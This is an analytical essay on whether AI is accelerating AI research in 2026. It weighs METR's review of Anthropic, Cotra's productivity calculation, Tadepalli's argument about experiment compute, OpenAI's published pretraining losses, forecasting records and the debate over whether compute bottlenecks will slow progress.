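Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, checks the figure by asking how productive researchers would have to be for progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps:

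1. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from larger training runs. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which is correct if methods normally supply between half and two thirds of progress. Because AI may not have caused all of the speed-up, she continues with a range of 2 to 3.
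2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute does not grow faster than before, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Researchers then have to work 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After some months of it, the same pace takes still more labour, so Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 times.

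Ten is close to the 12 that employees reported, but this is weak confirmation because the employees were guessing and each step of the calculation includes an assumption that could change the result by a factor of two. The third step also implies that AI has to make Anthropic's researchers more and more productive just to maintain the doubled pace, because the company can hire people only about as fast as before.

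### The bottlenecks METR did not find

METR looked for anything that might stop the trend and found no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It had not expected this when it began. It thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute.

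METR has little confidence in the finding about bottlenecks. Its view changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it warns that it may have missed important bottlenecks. The finding is also limited in scope. A shortage can slow progress without preventing it, and 12 months is a short time in an industry that orders its data centres one to three years ahead. Anthropic expected to receive many more chips, so the finding does not cover how it would fare without them.

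Readers cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but argued in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. His explanation is reasonable, but the public must rely on METR's judgement, and METR's team disagreed among themselves.

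Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that models from July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for investors that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, a judgement it based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

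### Whether extra experiments did part of the work

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the acceleration, but not growth in experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that experiment compute probably accounts for a large part of it. If AI helps researchers produce several times as many ideas, a sensible company will give them more chips to test those ideas.

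Tadepalli takes a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

*L*<sup>0.55</sup> × *C*<sup>0.45</sup>

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the compute a company uses for research and development. Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive. If compute stays the same, progress becomes 4<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 2.1, times as fast. If the company quadruples its research compute as well, progress becomes four times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, AI labour then supplies 55 percent of the gain and compute supplies 45 percent.

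This split divides the 80 percent of the acceleration that METR credits to AI into 44 percent from AI labour and 36 percent from extra compute. The other 20 percent comes from causes unrelated to AI.

The result depends on whether Anthropic increased its research compute in step with its researchers' productivity. No published figure confirms that it did. The summary of the data that METR saw lists training compute and spending on AI agents, but not experiment compute. Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. Its spending on compute for its own work grew about fivefold in a year, which fits Tadepalli's argument. But one year's growth cannot show whether research compute was growing faster than in earlier years, as it would have to be to explain an acceleration.

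The split also assumes that extra compute costs the same however much the company already uses. If each doubling makes the next unit more expensive, the company will add less compute, and AI labour will account for more of the speed-up. The same formula gives these shares for a company that keeps adding compute until the next unit costs more than it is worth:

| Rise in the cost of extra compute with each doubling | AI labour's share of the acceleration | Extra compute's share |
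|---|---|---|
| None | 44 percent | 36 percent |
| 20 percent | 51 percent | 29 percent |
| 50 percent | 57 percent | 23 percent |
| 100 percent | 62 percent | 18 percent |

The cost probably did rise in 2026. Chip rental prices rose sharply, and in the spring Anthropic was turning away customer demand, so every chip it moved to research cost it revenue. AI's share may therefore be somewhat more than half. But a different weight for labour can lower the share just as much. If labour has a weight of one third, as the figures Cunningham and colleagues cite suggest, AI's share falls to 27 percent, assuming the cost does not rise.

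METR and Tadepalli may also partly disagree about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought its researchers more chips because AI had made them more productive, then AI also caused the purchase, and METR could fairly credit AI with the whole effect. To judge the argument from scarce resources, it is more useful to ask what would have happened without the extra chips. In the example above, researchers who became four times as productive would still have sped up progress, but only about twofold instead of fourfold.

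Tadepalli's account may also explain why METR saw no bottleneck in experiment compute. A company that can get more chips whenever its researchers need them will not notice how much it depends on them. He concludes that his result favours rules that limit research compute. This agrees with the AI Futures Project's estimate that capping it would delay AI far more than waiting periods between models.

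### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI explains its own recent gains differently. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses so that developers could agree on limits based on a common measure. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that a model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e<sup>−0.99</sup>, or 37 percent. OpenAI measures the loss on its internal code, which the models did not see in training. The table combines Pachocki's figures with IT之家's figures for some of the models in between.

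| Model | Year | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37 percent |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | 40 percent |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 0.904 | 40 percent |
| GPT-4.5 | early 2025 | 0.876 | 42 percent |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 41 percent |
| Model behind the new mathematical results | 2026 | about 0.76 | 47 percent |

Apart from GPT-4.5, the loss hardly changed for two years after GPT-4. It then fell by about 0.14, considerably more than it had between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics when the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

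A shortage of chips is a more plausible explanation for the flat stretch than a shortage of text. A model the size of GPT-4.5 is expensive to serve to hundreds of millions of people, and with more chips OpenAI might have kept making its models larger. A shortage of text cannot explain the flat stretch by itself, because GPT-4.5 did better in the middle of it and later models did much better than GPT-4.5.

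The company had also found a better use for its chips: training models to reason step by step. Pachocki notes that this training does not lower a model's loss. That is why o1 could match GPT-4o's loss and still score more than 15 points higher on Anthropic's index. At the old rate, that gain would have taken about a year. So one kind of improvement paused during the flat stretch while another advanced quickly.

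The shortage of chips and the move to reasoning probably worked together. A company with limited chips uses them where they bring the largest gain, which in 2024 was reasoning. The published losses cannot show how much each factor mattered, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have done with twice the compute.

Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since OpenAI more than quadrupled its compute in 2025 and there are long delays between ordering a data centre and using it. If the company is right, pretraining in 2024 was held back partly by a lack of hardware and had not reached a limit.

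OpenAI thus gives AI much less credit than METR gives it at Anthropic. Both accounts may be correct, since pretraining loss and benchmark scores measure different things, and Kaplan reported large gains at Anthropic without much change in pretraining loss. But both rest on information that only the companies have.

Pachocki expects AI's role to grow. In mathematics, his company's models went from producing few results to many almost at once, and he thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. He admits that pretraining research depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but says researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. Amodei made the same point about CRISPR. But even a simple idea has to pass tests on models of several sizes before a company will risk it in a final training run, so models may not improve as suddenly as the ideas arrive.

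Loss will also become harder to interpret as it falls. Part of every text is unpredictable, so loss can't reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as it nears that minimum, while each small drop brings a larger gain in ability. If so, a future plateau in loss could be mistaken for a bottleneck.

### How the forecasters did

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI progress. The public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

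Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he also underestimated progress. He predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, and they reached 94 percent by September.

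Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research were also too low. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. thezvi found METR's result unsurprising and estimates that progress is several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

These errors are a reason to distrust confident predictions that a known shortage will soon slow AI down. They are weaker evidence about the shortages themselves, because the scores do not show why people expected so little progress. People may have overestimated the need for chips, or underestimated how many chips companies would buy. The second mistake was certainly common, and chip makers themselves made it when they planned their factories for 2026. Mathematics is also a favourable case for AI, since a computer can check many of the answers that models learn from. Company leaders, who knew most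 about the upcoming models, still expected slightly too much progress.

### Whether the present pace answers the argument

The record up to late 2026 shows more clearly than ever that machine learning has advanced fast, but its limits kept loosening. The world's stock of AI chips grew about 2.6-fold in the latest year, OpenAI's compute more than quadrupled in 2025, and Anthropic's spending on compute for its own work grew fivefold. The usual reply to the argument that scarce resources slow AI progress is that machine learning has always worked under these limits and still advanced fast. But nobody has yet observed a frontier laboratory whose AI workers keep improving while its compute stays the same.

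Two imaginary companies both double their research effort each year, one by quadrupling its experiment compute and the other by having AI do four times as much of the thinking. If effort depends on the square root of each input, their models improve at the same rate, and an outsider who sees only benchmark scores cannot tell the companies apart. But if chip deliveries stopped, effort would stop growing at the first company and keep doubling at the second. Anthropic was probably a mixture of the two in 2026, and METR and Tadepalli disagree about the proportions.

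A measured doubling is also weak evidence of how well labour can replace compute. The next table applies the substitution formula to Cotra's calculation, assuming that labour and experiment compute have equal weight, that better methods normally supply two thirds of progress, and that compute follows its old path. Each figure is the speed of AI progress as a multiple of its old speed, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

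| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| No limit | 4.1 | 22 | no ceiling |

If AI has made Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive, all three values of σ predict roughly the doubling that METR found. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is far too wide to show which value is correct. But without more compute, Anthropic could never go much faster than twice its present speed under the σ in the first column, whereas its speed would have no limit under the σ in the last.

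In 2026, chips were so scarce that old ones rose in price, and companies shut down products and rationed customers' access. In the same year, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before. A shortage like this shows that more chips would be useful, but it doesn't rule out faster progress.

People who think scarce resources will hold AI back can fairly claim that every recent speed-up involved a large increase in compute somewhere, and that OpenAI credits compute for much of its progress in 2026. Cotra's calculation also supports their view. If researchers really work ten times as fast and progress has only doubled, most of the extra speed has not led to faster progress, as Kelly and Amodei would expect.

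Their opponents can claim that the limits of 2026 were loose enough for progress to accelerate, and that AI's help was probably one of the main reasons. This counts especially against Chollet's version of the argument. He expected AI to improve at a steady rate however much people invested. Until October 2025, Anthropic's scores did rise along a straight line while its inputs multiplied, much as he expected, but they have risen almost twice as fast since then. Chollet could answer that growth in research compute may have sped up too. That explanation, which Tadepalli offers, would then have to account for nearly all of the change, and Tadepalli himself attributes the largest share to AI.

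Neither side can tell from past progress what would happen if the stock of chips stayed fixed. Moonshot may come closer to that situation than any other leading developer in 2027, if it loses its rented computing abroad while AI agents continue to improve. But it could still learn from competitors with more chips, so even its results would understate how much computing matters.
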